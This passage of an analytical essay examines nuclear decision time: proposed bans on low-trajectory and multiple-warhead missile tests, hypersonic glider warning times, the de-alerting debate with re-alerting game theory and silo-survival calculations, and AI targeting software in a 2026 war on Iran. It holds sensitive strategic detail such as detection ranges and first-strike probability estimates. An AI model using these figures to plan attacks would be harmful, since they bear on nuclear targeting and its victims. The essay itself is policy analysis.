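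Even a perfect ban would leave submarines able to fire from near the coast on standard paths. Gronlund and Wright therefore suggested that deeply cutting or eliminating submarine missiles might be desirable. This conflicts with Schelling's support for submarines, because a submarine gives its own government more time to decide but can shorten the opponent's. Keeping each country's submarines far from the other's coast would preserve the first effect and reduce the second.

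Washington proposed a ban on low trajectories during the SALT II talks, but dropped the idea when Soviet negotiators tied it to other measures, such as zones restricting where missile submarines could go. Gorbachev proposed a ban to Reagan in December 1987. In May 1988 the House of Representatives voted to prohibit American tests of low trajectories as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, but Reagan vetoed the defence bill containing the measure. Later talks stalled partly because the Soviets seemed to want low trajectories to fly under American space-based missile defences, which could not hit anything below about 100 kilometres. Gronlund and Wright thought a test ban would need continued support for the ABM Treaty. That treaty is no longer in force and the United States is again planning interceptors in space, so Russia and China have the same reason to keep low trajectories available.

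### The missed ban on multiple-warhead tests

The superpowers had an earlier chance to stop a destabilising weapon by stopping its tests. In the late 1960s both were working on missiles with several warheads, and the United States was ahead in developing MIRVs, which could aim each warhead at a separate target. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs to get through Soviet missile defences. Critics warned that they would give an advantage to whichever side struck first and push both sides towards "fire on warning" policies, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969). By then, 113 members of the House had sponsored resolutions calling for a moratorium.

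Timing mattered because each side could observe the other's tests but could not see how many warheads sat on a missile in its silo. Once one country had tested the weapon enough to trust it, the other would have to assume that the first was deploying it. The subcommittee's report calls this the "point of no return". In October 1969, the subcommittee found no firm evidence that either side had passed that point. American tests were due to end in June 1970.

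President Nixon did not seek a ban. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, argued for one in 1969. Smith warned that an agreement that left some weapons unrestricted would merely redirect the competition towards them. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped that multiple warheads would preserve an American advantage. The Soviet Union began deploying multiple warheads of its own in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

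Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon rejects this excuse, arguing that officials knew at the time what would follow. He also thinks the United States could have monitored a flight-test ban without inspectors, as a government advisory committee told Nixon. In Krepon's view, officials in Washington and Moscow simply wanted the freedom to build MIRVs.

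It is less clear that the Soviet Union would have agreed to a ban. Kissinger wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the Soviets ignored American hints about one. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, said the Americans made little effort because by 1970 they had the weapons ready while the Soviet Union had not begun testing (quoted by Arms Control Wonk, 2009). William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to seek a ban the key decision of the SALT I talks, but doubted that Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and Moscow.

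Dobrynin's account suggests why the opportunity was so brief. A ban in 1969 would have required the United States to give up a lead and the Soviet Union to accept that only the Americans had useful test data. A ban would have been fairer before either country had tested the weapon, but fewer officials would have seen the danger then. By the time of START II, 24 years later, both countries had thousands of the warheads.

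### Are hypersonic gliders faster than ballistic missiles?

Current proposals for test limits concentrate on hypersonic gliders, whose speed advantage is smaller than their reputation suggests. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compared a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, with a ballistic warhead of equal mass on the same rocket. *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015) had already estimated the HTV-2's ratio of lift to drag from Pentagon data on its test flights, which illustrates how much a test can reveal.

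In Tracy and Wright's model, the glider begins its glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at 6.1 kilometres a second. Drag then slows it, halving its speed after about 6,000 kilometres of gliding. If it averages 5.2 kilometres a second over the first 5,000 kilometres of the glide, it reaches a target 8,100 kilometres from the launch site about 26 minutes after launch. A ballistic warhead on a standard path takes around 30 minutes, because it climbs more than 1,000 kilometres and comes down again, but on a depressed trajectory it arrives before the glider.

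A ban on gliders alone would therefore leave a faster substitute available. An attacker could put a manoeuvring warhead on a ballistic missile and fly the missile on a low path. The United States has tested several such warheads, and Tracy and Wright calculate that one with a simple lifting shape would arrive 15 to 30 seconds sooner than an ordinary warhead on the same kind of path. A minimum test height for all long-range missiles would cover both gliders and low-flying ballistic missiles.

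### Late detection

Gliders can still sharply reduce warning time because they stay below a radar's horizon until late in the flight, as do the low-flying missiles that threaten ships. The table gives rough estimates for a radar 20 metres above the ground at the target.

| Weapon | Distance at which the radar could first see it | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead near its highest point, on an 8,100 km standard flight | About 4,000 km | About 15 minutes |
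| Glider 37 km up, averaging 3 km a second | About 700 km | About 4 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile 50 m up, at 0.25 km a second | About 48 km | About 3 minutes |

The glider's whole flight is only about four minutes shorter than the ballistic warhead's, but the radar detects it 11 minutes later. The cruise missile in this example flies at a twelfth of the glider's speed, yet it leaves slightly less warning time. A stealthy cruise missile, which reflects little of the radar's signal, could get closer before the radar detected it.

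Other sensors change these results. An early-warning satellite would detect the glider's rocket soon after launch, giving a country more than 20 minutes' notice over this distance. Air friction also makes the glider hot enough for satellites to follow. Tracy and Wright estimate that the older American system could see a glider that began its glide at 6 kilometres a second for the first 19 minutes, and the newer system for almost all of it. A cruise missile produces no comparable rocket plume, but a radar aircraft flying at 9 kilometres could in principle see one about 420 kilometres away, which at the missile's speed would be 28 minutes before impact. Better detection gains more time against a slow weapon than against a fast one.

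How much warning is lost therefore depends heavily on who is defending. The United States and Russia have early-warning satellites, and China has been building a system with Russian help. A country that relies on ground radar would lose much more warning time against gliders. Tracy and Wright's results are for intercontinental flights. Gliders built for regional wars usually start more slowly and stay cooler, so a satellite might detect the launch and then lose track of the glider.

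Even a well-equipped defender may struggle to identify the target. Tracy and Wright's glider could still travel 400 kilometres forward or turn up to 200 kilometres to the side after the newer satellites lost sight of it, so its target could be anywhere in an area about the size of Pennsylvania. Officers would know early that a missile was coming but might learn only in the last minutes whether it was heading for an airfield or a nuclear command post. Manoeuvrability can therefore reduce decision time by slowing assessment, even when the flight is no shorter.

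### Proposals to limit hypersonic weapons

Klare's suggested moratorium on flight tests was one of several such proposals. The physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a test ban in 2015, when most hypersonic missile programmes were still experimental. As of late 2026, it is too late to stop the first generation. Russia put Avangard into service in December 2019 and has fired two other hypersonic missiles at Ukraine, the air-launched Kinzhal and the Zircon cruise missile. China paraded its DF-17, a shorter-range missile that carries a glider, in 2019. The United States has been slower. Its army missed a September 2025 deadline to field the first battery of Dark Eagle, a ground-launched glider, and then aimed for early 2026.

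A moratorium now would face the same problem as in 1969, except that the United States would be the side with less testing experience. Russia and China would keep the weapons they had already tested. A moratorium could still prevent more advanced types, and over the years it would reduce every country's confidence in its existing ones. It would also affect countries that started later, such as Britain, which began a hypersonic programme in 2023, and Japan, whose defence ministry requested about 80 billion yen for its own in the 2024 financial year.

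Numerical caps would let countries keep the missiles they have. Caps work best for gliders on intercontinental missiles in silos, such as Avangard under New START. Smaller missiles on trucks, ships and aircraft would be much harder to count, particularly where the same launcher can fire other weapons.

Export controls would slow the spread of the technology without requiring anyone to disarm. In 2017, RAND researchers led by Richard Speier proposed that the United States, Russia and China refuse to export complete hypersonic missiles and their main components. All three had an interest in this because new owners could threaten any of them. Such controls could protect decision time in regions that do not yet have the weapons, but they would not give the three exporters more time to respond to one another.

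### Would a ban address the wrong danger?

Kuhn (2024), in *No Quick Solutions*, objects that all these proposals focus on the weapon when the danger lies in how militaries plan to fight. In a war with China, he expects the United States to attack hundreds or thousands of targets on the Chinese mainland. Hypersonic missiles would have a role against targets that move, such as mobile missile launchers, but ordinary cruise missiles could carry out most of the strikes. The campaign would almost certainly damage parts of China's nuclear forces, whether or not the United States intended it. Chinese leaders would then decide whether to use nuclear weapons based on the whole campaign, and the speed of any one missile would matter little.

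Kuhn also doubts that gliders create new kinds of confusion. China's DF-26 ballistic missile can already carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and cruise missiles have long been able to change course and conceal their targets. He thinks analysts overestimate how much time stealthy cruise missiles leave for a response, because these missiles are so hard to detect. He would prefer US plans that avoid striking an enemy's mainland, such as a distant naval blockade of China or stronger defences for US allies. In his view, a ban on hypersonic missiles would restrict only an expensive niche weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) gives a similarly low estimate of their military value.

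Kuhn's argument applies to a war that has already begun. After a week of bombing, a Chinese leader would not need to study one missile's flight path to know that the United States was attacking. But the best-documented false alarms of the Cold War came in peacetime, when officers had to judge a few signals on a screen with no ongoing war to explain them. A weapon that radar detects late would give officers less time to make that judgment, whatever the other side's plans.

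The plan and the weapon also depend on each other. Some of the mobile launchers that fast missiles are meant to hit carry the nuclear missiles a country would need to retaliate. Using hypersonic missiles against mobile launchers may therefore be among the most dangerous parts of the campaign that Kuhn wants to avoid. Satellites cannot verify a promise about war plans, and a new president could reverse that promise with an order. If the weapons are as expensive and marginal as Kuhn believes, governments would lose little by limiting them, and having little to lose helped make the ABM and INF treaties possible.

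A test limit cannot answer his objection about cruise missiles. They are cheaper and more numerous than gliders and may leave a defender just as little time. They always fly low, so a minimum height would make no sense for them. An army can also test their range by flying them in loops over its own territory, or disguise the tests, as Russia did with the 9M729. A government would probably protect more decision time against these missiles by buying radar aircraft or making sure its forces and leaders could survive a surprise attack.

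## What does the dispute over taking nuclear weapons off alert show?

A country can also gain time by slowing its own weapons. If its missiles need a day of preparation, nobody can fire them within minutes of a false alarm. For this reason, reformers have urged the United States and Russia since the end of the Cold War to take their nuclear forces off alert. Most of the officials responsible for those forces have replied that doing so would make a crisis more dangerous. The dispute is a useful test for any rule that deliberately slows weapons.

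### Pins, rocks and missing warheads

Two American weapons laboratories examined the proposals in the late 1990s. Lawrence Livermore's *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998) argued against the whole idea. Sandia's *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001) was more sympathetic and judged each measure by the same criteria. The table combines their assessments with the measures that Brown and Lewis list and an estimate from *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010), by a former US arms control official.

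| Measure | Delay it adds | How another country could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pin open a safety switch in each silo, so that launch signals cannot reach the missile | Minutes to hours | Almost impossible, even with inspectors |
| Cover the silo doors with rocks or soil, or disable their opening mechanism | Hours | Inspectors visit a sample of silos; a fake covering could deceive satellites |
| Disable the missile's power or guidance | Hours to days | Inspectors examine a sample and sensors watch the silo doors, but a hidden backup part might remain |
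| Remove the warheads | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for a large number | Inspectors examine a sample of missiles and sensors watch the silo doors |
| Keep submarines at sea in a lower state of readiness | Hours to about a day | No known method |
| Keep submarines out of range of their targets | A day or more of sailing | A submarine chosen by the other side surfaces, and observers fly out to confirm where it is |

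Removing the warheads adds the most time and is among the easier measures to check, but it creates new targets. Bailey and Barish warned that if the United States kept its warheads in a few depots, an enemy could use only a few weapons to cripple its ability to retaliate. A submarine that had to return to port to collect its warheads would no longer be hidden. Bruce Blair, the leading advocate of de-alerting, suggested storing the warheads in empty silos instead of depots. He also thought the United States might need years to put warheads back on all its silo-based missiles, because it had too few trained crews and too little equipment.

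Karas set out five criteria for a stable arrangement. Each side must be able to verify that the other has complied. The cost must be bearable, especially for Russia. The measures must not make either side's forces much easier to destroy. Reversing them must take both sides about the same time. Negotiating them must not delay treaties that reduce the number of weapons.

Equal reversal times are especially hard to arrange. If each country could reload one missile a day, and each Russian missile carried ten warheads while each American missile carried one, Russia would have 100 warheads ready after ten days and the United States only ten. The United States could also load its bombers within days, however. Karas found no measure that convincingly met all five criteria, except when applied to weapons the two countries already planned to eliminate. He added that the criteria matter less to anyone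 who believes a few hundred surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack.

### Why 1991 did not settle the matter

President George H. W. Bush took bombers and some silo missiles off alert in September 1991 without negotiating first. The bombers had been ready to take off within 15 minutes. The missiles were 450 ageing Minuteman IIs, which a treaty already required the United States to destroy. Technicians installed safety switches over a few days, but removing the missiles and demolishing the silos took until the end of 1997. Bush also ordered short-range nuclear weapons off ships and attack submarines. He gave up nuclear artillery shells in Europe, again without negotiating, saying that talks would only prolong their life. In early 1992 Russia announced similar steps for its short-range weapons and said it had halved its missile submarine patrols.

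Ford considers this a weak precedent, because it is easy to de-alert weapons that nobody wants to keep. Nobody wanted to keep the Minuteman IIs, but the United States did keep its bombers and has left them off alert. NATO also kept its nuclear-capable fighter aircraft in Europe but lengthened the time needed to prepare them from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. Kristensen and McKinzie note that two years before the weapons were removed from the ships, General Colin Powell had warned that reloading them in a crisis might send an exaggerated signal. He then carried out the removal himself, and no race to reload followed. Throughout, however, both countries kept hundreds of long-range missiles ready to fire. The episode is good evidence that partial de-alerting can last, but it doesn't show what would happen if nothing remained on alert.

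In April 1999, the Pentagon formally rejected going further. Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that many of the proposed measures could not be verified. He said those that could, such as removing warheads, would be "highly destabilizing in a crisis", because putting the warheads back might start a dangerous chain of events. Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration's 2010 nuclear policy review kept the existing posture, on the grounds that an adversary might attack before re-alerting was complete.

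Britain partly de-alerted its nuclear force in 1998, when it announced that the missile submarine it keeps at sea would normally need days of notice to fire, rather than the minutes it had needed during the Cold War. But it refused to store the warheads ashore, arguing that this could force a government into "earlier and hastier decision making" if relations deteriorated. Britain could accept a long delay because the submarine was hidden and already carried everything it needed to fire.

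### The re-alerting race as a game

The American refusals stem from fear of a re-alerting race, in which each side hurries to restore its readiness and may strike before the other has finished. Ford compares this to the mobilisation of 1914. Germany's war plan required victories before Russia's larger army was ready, so when Russia began to mobilise, Germany had a strong reason to attack immediately. A nuclear version might go as follows.

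1. Two countries have removed their warheads, and each needs a week to reload a useful number.
2. A crisis begins. Both would prefer that neither reloads.
3. Each fears that the other will start first, leaving it with no weapons ready against an opponent that has some.
4. One starts reloading as a precaution. The other notices and does the same.
5. For a few days, the country that started first could destroy the other's missiles and depots. After that it loses the advantage.
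6. The country that is behind knows this and may fire the first missiles it has ready, for fear of losing them.

The table uses illustrative numbers to show why the race begins even though neither country wants it. Each number is the value of an outcome to one country, with 10 as the best.

| | The opponent waits | The opponent reloads |
|---|---|---|
| The country waits | 10 | 0 |
| The country reloads | 7 | 4 |

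If the country is sure that its opponent will wait, it should wait too, because 10 is better than 7. If it thinks the chance that its opponent will wait is q, waiting is worth 10q on average and reloading is worth 7q + 4(1 − q). Waiting is better only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent, and q is likely to fall in a crisis.

Better inspection does not fully solve the problem because, as Ford points out, it would quickly reveal that the other side had started to reload, which would speed up the response. With poor inspection, each side could suspect the other of reloading in secret, which would lower q from the start.

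The physicist David Wright argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”* (2016) that the United States can decline to race because its submarines at sea already deter an attack. He sees no good reason to re-alert silo missiles in a crisis, since doing so would only increase the chance of a mistaken launch. In the table, having submarines raises the value of waiting while the opponent reloads. Once that value is above 4, waiting is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so the race never starts. But this works only for a country that has submarines at sea. Russia sent none on patrol in 2002, so it would have had much more reason to reload.

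Kristensen and McKinzie make a different objection. Both countries already plan to raise their readiness in a crisis by sending more submarines to sea, loading bombers and moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons. The opponent could mistake any of this for preparation to attack. Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that if a re-alerting race is dangerous, today's postures are just as dangerous. They are right about the crisis preparations, but their conclusion goes too far. A country with hundreds of missiles ready to fire can fall behind in these preparations without being defenceless, so its opponent gains much less by getting ahead than it would in a re-alerting race.

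A recent case fits both views. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin ordered his nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty". The United States left its alert level unchanged and postponed a missile test. It could wait, as Wright would expect, but it also already had silo missiles on alert, so waiting had very little downside.

### Would enough weapons survive?

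Based on the two countries' forces in 2012, Kristensen and McKinzie also calculated what would happen if one took all its nuclear weapons off alert and the other secretly prepared a surprise attack. The attacker would aim two warheads at each silo. The United States would need about 516 warheads to attack Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia would need about 943 to attack America's. On average, 37 Russian silo warheads would survive an American attack, and 88 American ones would survive a Russian attack. Using Pentagon software, they estimated that 37 Russian warheads could cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities. They concluded that a surprise attack would be suicidal even against forces that were entirely off alert.

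The calculation leaves out submarines at sea, which would add many more American warheads. It also assumes an unlikely event, because by Karas's estimates a country that had removed its warheads would need weeks or months to reload hundreds of missiles, and would have to hide the work throughout. But 37 is only an average. Most Russian silo warheads sat on missiles that carried six or ten each, so the 37 might represent fewer than ten missiles, and with a little luck the attacker could face far fewer warheads. Someone would also have to order the surviving weapons to be fired. Blair's main concern, as Ford describes it, was that an attack might spare many weapons but wreck the command system that controls them.

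A smaller example makes the reasoning easier to test. Two countries each have ten silo missiles carrying ten warheads apiece, all off alert. One of them readies two missiles first and fires two warheads at each of the other's silos. Each silo missile has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, so the chance of destroying all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.599

There is therefore about a 40 per cent chance that at least one missile survives and can hit ten cities. Kristensen and McKinzie consider this risk unacceptable for any attacker.

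The multiplication assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others', but in this example all 20 attacking warheads travel on just two missiles. If one of those fails, all ten silo missiles are more likely to survive. Suppose that each attacking missile has a 10 per cent chance of failing completely, and that its warheads are accurate enough to keep the average chance of destroying a silo missile at 95 per cent. The chance of destroying all ten then rises to 71 per cent, and the chance of retaliation falls from 40 per cent to 29, because the silo missiles that survive are concentrated in fewer attacks. If the ten silo missiles always survived or were destroyed together, the chance of retaliation would be 5 per cent.

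The attacker could also use more warheads, such as four for each silo. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying each missile rises to 99.75 per cent and the chance of retaliation falls to about 2.5 per cent. The attacker would still have 60 warheads left. In practice, the first explosions might destroy some of the later warheads, so the real chance of retaliation would probably be higher. Even so, the 40 per cent figure is little reassurance about small forces with many warheads on each missile.

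Kristensen and McKinzie accept that such forces are a poor choice but argue, more importantly, that governments can arrange their weapons differently. As a first phase, they proposed removing the warheads from two-thirds of America's Minuteman III missiles and all of Russia's SS-19s. That would have left about 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert, far more than either country needed for retaliation, while inspectors gained experience in checking the rest.

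Even a likely retaliation may not deter a leader who expects an attack anyway. Ford gives the example of Japan in 1941. Its leaders knew that attacking the US fleet at Pearl Harbor might start a long war that they could not win, but they expected economic strangulation if they did nothing. A leader who thought only about how many cities the country would lose would strike first if:

chance that the opponent attacks × cities lost in that attack > cities lost, on average, to retaliation

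In the original example, half a missile survives a first strike on average, enough to destroy five of the attacker's cities in retaliation. If an attack by the opponent would destroy 50, striking first looks better once the leader puts the chance of that attack above 10 per cent. A chance that high is very unlikely in peacetime but conceivable in a severe crisis. If 25 warheads would survive to retaliate, the leader would have to be more than 50 per cent sure of an attack. If 50 would survive, striking first would not be worthwhile even if the leader were certain of an attack. No leader would decide by such a formula, but it shows why a force that deters in calm times may be too small in a crisis.

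### Two ways of measuring the time

Ford mainly argues that both camps want leaders to have more time but are measuring different periods. Advocates of de-alerting look at the minutes between a warning and when the missiles would land. Their opponents look at the days or weeks of a worsening crisis before a leader feels forced to do something that looks like preparing to attack. De-alerting lengthens the first period and may shorten the second. A country that needs a week to reload its missiles has to start a week before it might want them, when diplomacy could still succeed.

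In July 2012, former officials disagreed about whether keeping nuclear missiles on alert gives a president more time to decide. Keith Payne, who had helped write the 2001 review of nuclear policy, told Congress that a silo missile "gives the President the most time to consider options because it is prompt". A group that included General James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces, said that missiles on alert severely limited the president's chance to deliberate. Payne's claim makes sense while a crisis is developing, because the president can put off a decision knowing the missiles are always ready, but the group's claim makes sense after an alarm, when the missiles may be destroyed within minutes.

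Karas compares de-alerting to two gunslingers who leave their guns with the barkeeper before playing cards. They can still fetch the guns and fight, but they may reconsider on the way. Opponents of de-alerting worry that one of them might reach the bar first. Kristensen and McKinzie reply that a race to re-alert lasting three months is much better than one lasting three hours. This is probably right if neither side can turn a temporary lead into a successful attack, which again depends on how much of the other side's arsenal would survive.

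Ford would leave the missiles ready to launch but remove the reasons for launching them early. He recommends command and communications systems that could survive an attack, and better missile defences. Making the command systems survivable directly addresses Blair's concern and threatens nobody. Improving missile defences is riskier, because it could revive the fear behind the ABM Treaty that one side's defences would stop the other's retaliation.

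American and Russian experts at a 2009 seminar in Switzerland also stressed that nuclear forces had to remain able to survive an attack. According to the EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009), they saw no fundamental obstacle to lowering readiness, provided that governments did not treat it as a narrow technical fix. But some Russians thought it almost impossible to ensure that both sides would need the same time to return their forces to alert, and to verify this by inspection.

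### Changing the orders instead of the hardware

Brown and Lewis would change the military's orders rather than its missiles, so that it plans to wait days before any retaliation. They fear that physical delays alone could backfire, because if war plans still required a quick response, the president would be under pressure in a crisis to start re-alerting early enough to respond in time. The Obama administration took a small step in this direction in 2013, when it told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

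Other countries cannot see a change of orders, so it would do little to persuade them to relax, and a later president could reverse it. But it protects a country from its own false alarms even if no other country does the same. Karas thinks it could eventually reassure others too. A country that plans to wait has less use for weapons designed to destroy missiles in their silos, because many of the silos would be empty by the time it fired. If it gave those weapons up, its opponent would have less reason to stay on alert.

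A formal promise would need careful wording. At the seminar in Switzerland, one American expert used "launch on warning" for an attack ordered when an enemy seems committed to striking but has not yet begun, which Russian officers would call a pre-emptive strike. The Russians have a separate term for firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands, which Americans usually call "launch under attack". A promise to give up launch on warning could still allow launch under attack, the practice that worries reformers.

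Retired Admiral James Winnefeld, who once commanded NORAD, proposed another option, "decide under attack". As Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Prove It Before You Use It*, the president could respond to a warning by ordering a retaliation that would take place only after a delay. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president or cut communications, the forces would carry out the order anyway. The president would no longer have to choose between launching on doubtful evidence and risking the loss of any chance to respond.

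The danger of a delayed launch order is that it would lead to war if a needed cancellation failed to get through. A president would probably give a cancellable order more readily than a final one. Suppose one false alarm in 100 would lead to an immediate launch under the present system, but 20 in 100 would lead to a delayed order under the new one. The new system would be safer only if fewer than one in 20 cancellations failed. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack and then disrupt communications. They reply that the ordinary networks would still work after a false alarm, so the president would have several ways to send the cancellation.

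Waiting also means that the silo missiles would have to survive the attack. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of them would probably survive, whereas Kristensen and McKinzie expected 88 to survive. The difference matters less for the president's decision than for the silo force, because American submarines could retaliate in either case.

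### Alert postures in late 2026

In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that the United States had about 920 warheads on alert and Russia about 890. Britain and France had far fewer, at lower readiness, and China had none. The overall situation has changed little for the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that about 2,100 warheads worldwide were on high alert in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian.

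The United States keeps about 400 silo missiles, almost all ready to launch within minutes, and some of its submarines at sea are on alert too. Congress has for years barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of the silo missiles. In 2023 a bipartisan commission recommended preparing to put part of the future bomber fleet on continuous alert, which would reverse the 1991 decision to take bombers off alert.

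Russia's posture is harder to judge. Its commanders have claimed that at least 96 per cent of its land-based missiles are ready to launch within seconds. Kristensen and McKinzie thought this was true of some silo missiles, but that only 15 to 20 per cent of mobile missiles were on alert. Under its published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, Russia could use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against it, which leaves open the option of firing before any warhead lands.

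The largest change is in China. For decades it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and it kept this de-alerted force through several crises, although American officials called such forces unstable. When its leaders came to fear that missiles from American submarines could destroy their silos, they at first built mobile missiles. China has since built three large fields of new silos. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles and was developing the ability to launch on warning. SIPRI thinks that China may now keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime. China's experience suggests that a country can keep slow forces for a long time, but only while it believes that enough of them would survive an attack.

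### A limit that holds in a crisis

Opponents of de-alerting worry about whether it would hold in a crisis, and the same concern applies to any limit on speed. Governments would find such a limit easiest to obey in calm times, when they need it least. In a crisis, whether a country obeyed would depend on what it stood to lose if its opponent did not. A country that could withstand a first attack and still respond could wait to see what its opponent did, and the opponent would gain little by cheating. But if waiting might mean defeat, even a government that wanted the limit to last would have reason to abandon it first.

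The time it takes to reverse a limit also matters. If reversal takes months, most crises will end before either side finishes. If it takes hours or days, one side can get ahead and may be tempted to use its lead. If both sides can drop the limit in seconds, as they could with most software, neither gains much of a lead, but either could drop it at the first serious alarm.

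## Which AI-era capabilities shorten decision time, and could they be restricted?

AI can speed up decisions even without new missiles. It shortens decision time most in choosing targets, shooting down missiles as they climb, warning of nuclear attack, and attacking computer networks. In all four, some of the speed displaces human judgement and some is useful. A restriction is therefore worthwhile only if it can remove the harmful speed without losing too much of the useful speed.

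### Targeting software in the Iran war

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the system produces a recommendation.

1. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
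2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets and mark them with yellow boxes on the user's screen.
3. The user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that users could draw up target lists with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The combined system could rank targets by importance, read damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. A person still orders each attack, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave all of this legal.

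The campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows the pace this allows. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. They struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. A Pentagon official told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*) that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September.

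These totals don't show how much the software contributed, because the number of available aircraft and bombs also limits a campaign. A better comparison comes from a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

Iranian commanders lost time because American forces could find and strike new targets before the Iranians recovered. American reviewers may also have lost time, depending on how their commanders used the hours Maven saved. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour job, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software did all the gathering, analysts could spend the full ten hours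 on one target, or spend 18 minutes on each and get through 33. A commander judged by the number of targets will probably keep the analysis to 18 minutes.

#### How control can vanish while a person still approves

Amoroso and colleagues argue that the usual test of human control, whether a person made the final decision, misses this problem. They propose an extended test for decision-support systems, under which approving every strike is not enough. For their control to be meaningful, the people in charge must also be able to check whether what the machine reports is true, form a considered view of its advice, estimate an attack's likely effects, and reject the advice if necessary.

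They give several reasons why reviewers tend to agree with the machine even when nobody orders them to. The list of targets is in front of the reviewer, while evidence against a target takes effort to find. The recommendation also acts as an anchor, so later judgements stay close to it. Finally, an officer who wrongly overrules the software will take the blame and risk their career, whereas one who follows it can blame the software. The Israeli systems reportedly made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. At 100 targets a day, that would mean about ten wrong targets unless reviewers caught them.

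Reviewers can check the few facts most likely to be wrong, such as who uses a building now, without repeating the machine's whole analysis. The tradeoff between speed and review is therefore real but less stark than an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief suggests. The essay argues that if reviewers redo the machine's work, the military loses most of the speed it wanted, and that otherwise there is little point in having them.

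CSIS is more optimistic and says that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The evidence on civilian harm doesn't support this so far, though it is hard to interpret. On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Both accounts could be true, since software that uses an old map will repeat its mistakes. A longer review would have helped only if someone had checked the map against a more recent source.

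An earlier case concerns detection more than speed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also examined strikes in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The military keeps secret which strikes the software assisted, so comparing the years before and after its introduction cannot show what Maven caused.

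#### Limiting the workload

A ban on targeting software would also take away useful information, because Maven shows commanders where civilians and friendly forces are. The Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. A treaty could not remove only the harmful speed, because no separate component produces it.

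A narrower rule could limit how many targets each reviewer may approve in a shift. Suppose two people must each spend half an hour on every target. Reviewing 340 targets a day would take 340 hours, or about 43 people working eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would require 125 people. A military with 100,000 Maven users could probably train that many reviewers, so careful review of buildings and other fixed targets looks feasible even at the pace of the Iran war. But a mobile missile launcher may drive away during the half hour. Commanders would want an exemption for moving targets, and some would apply it too broadly.

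The Pentagon would still resist an outside limit. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered Maven to become a permanent programme, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how it might treat a supplier that tried to impose a limit. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and has made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to provide AI on classified networks.

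### Hitting missiles while their engines burn

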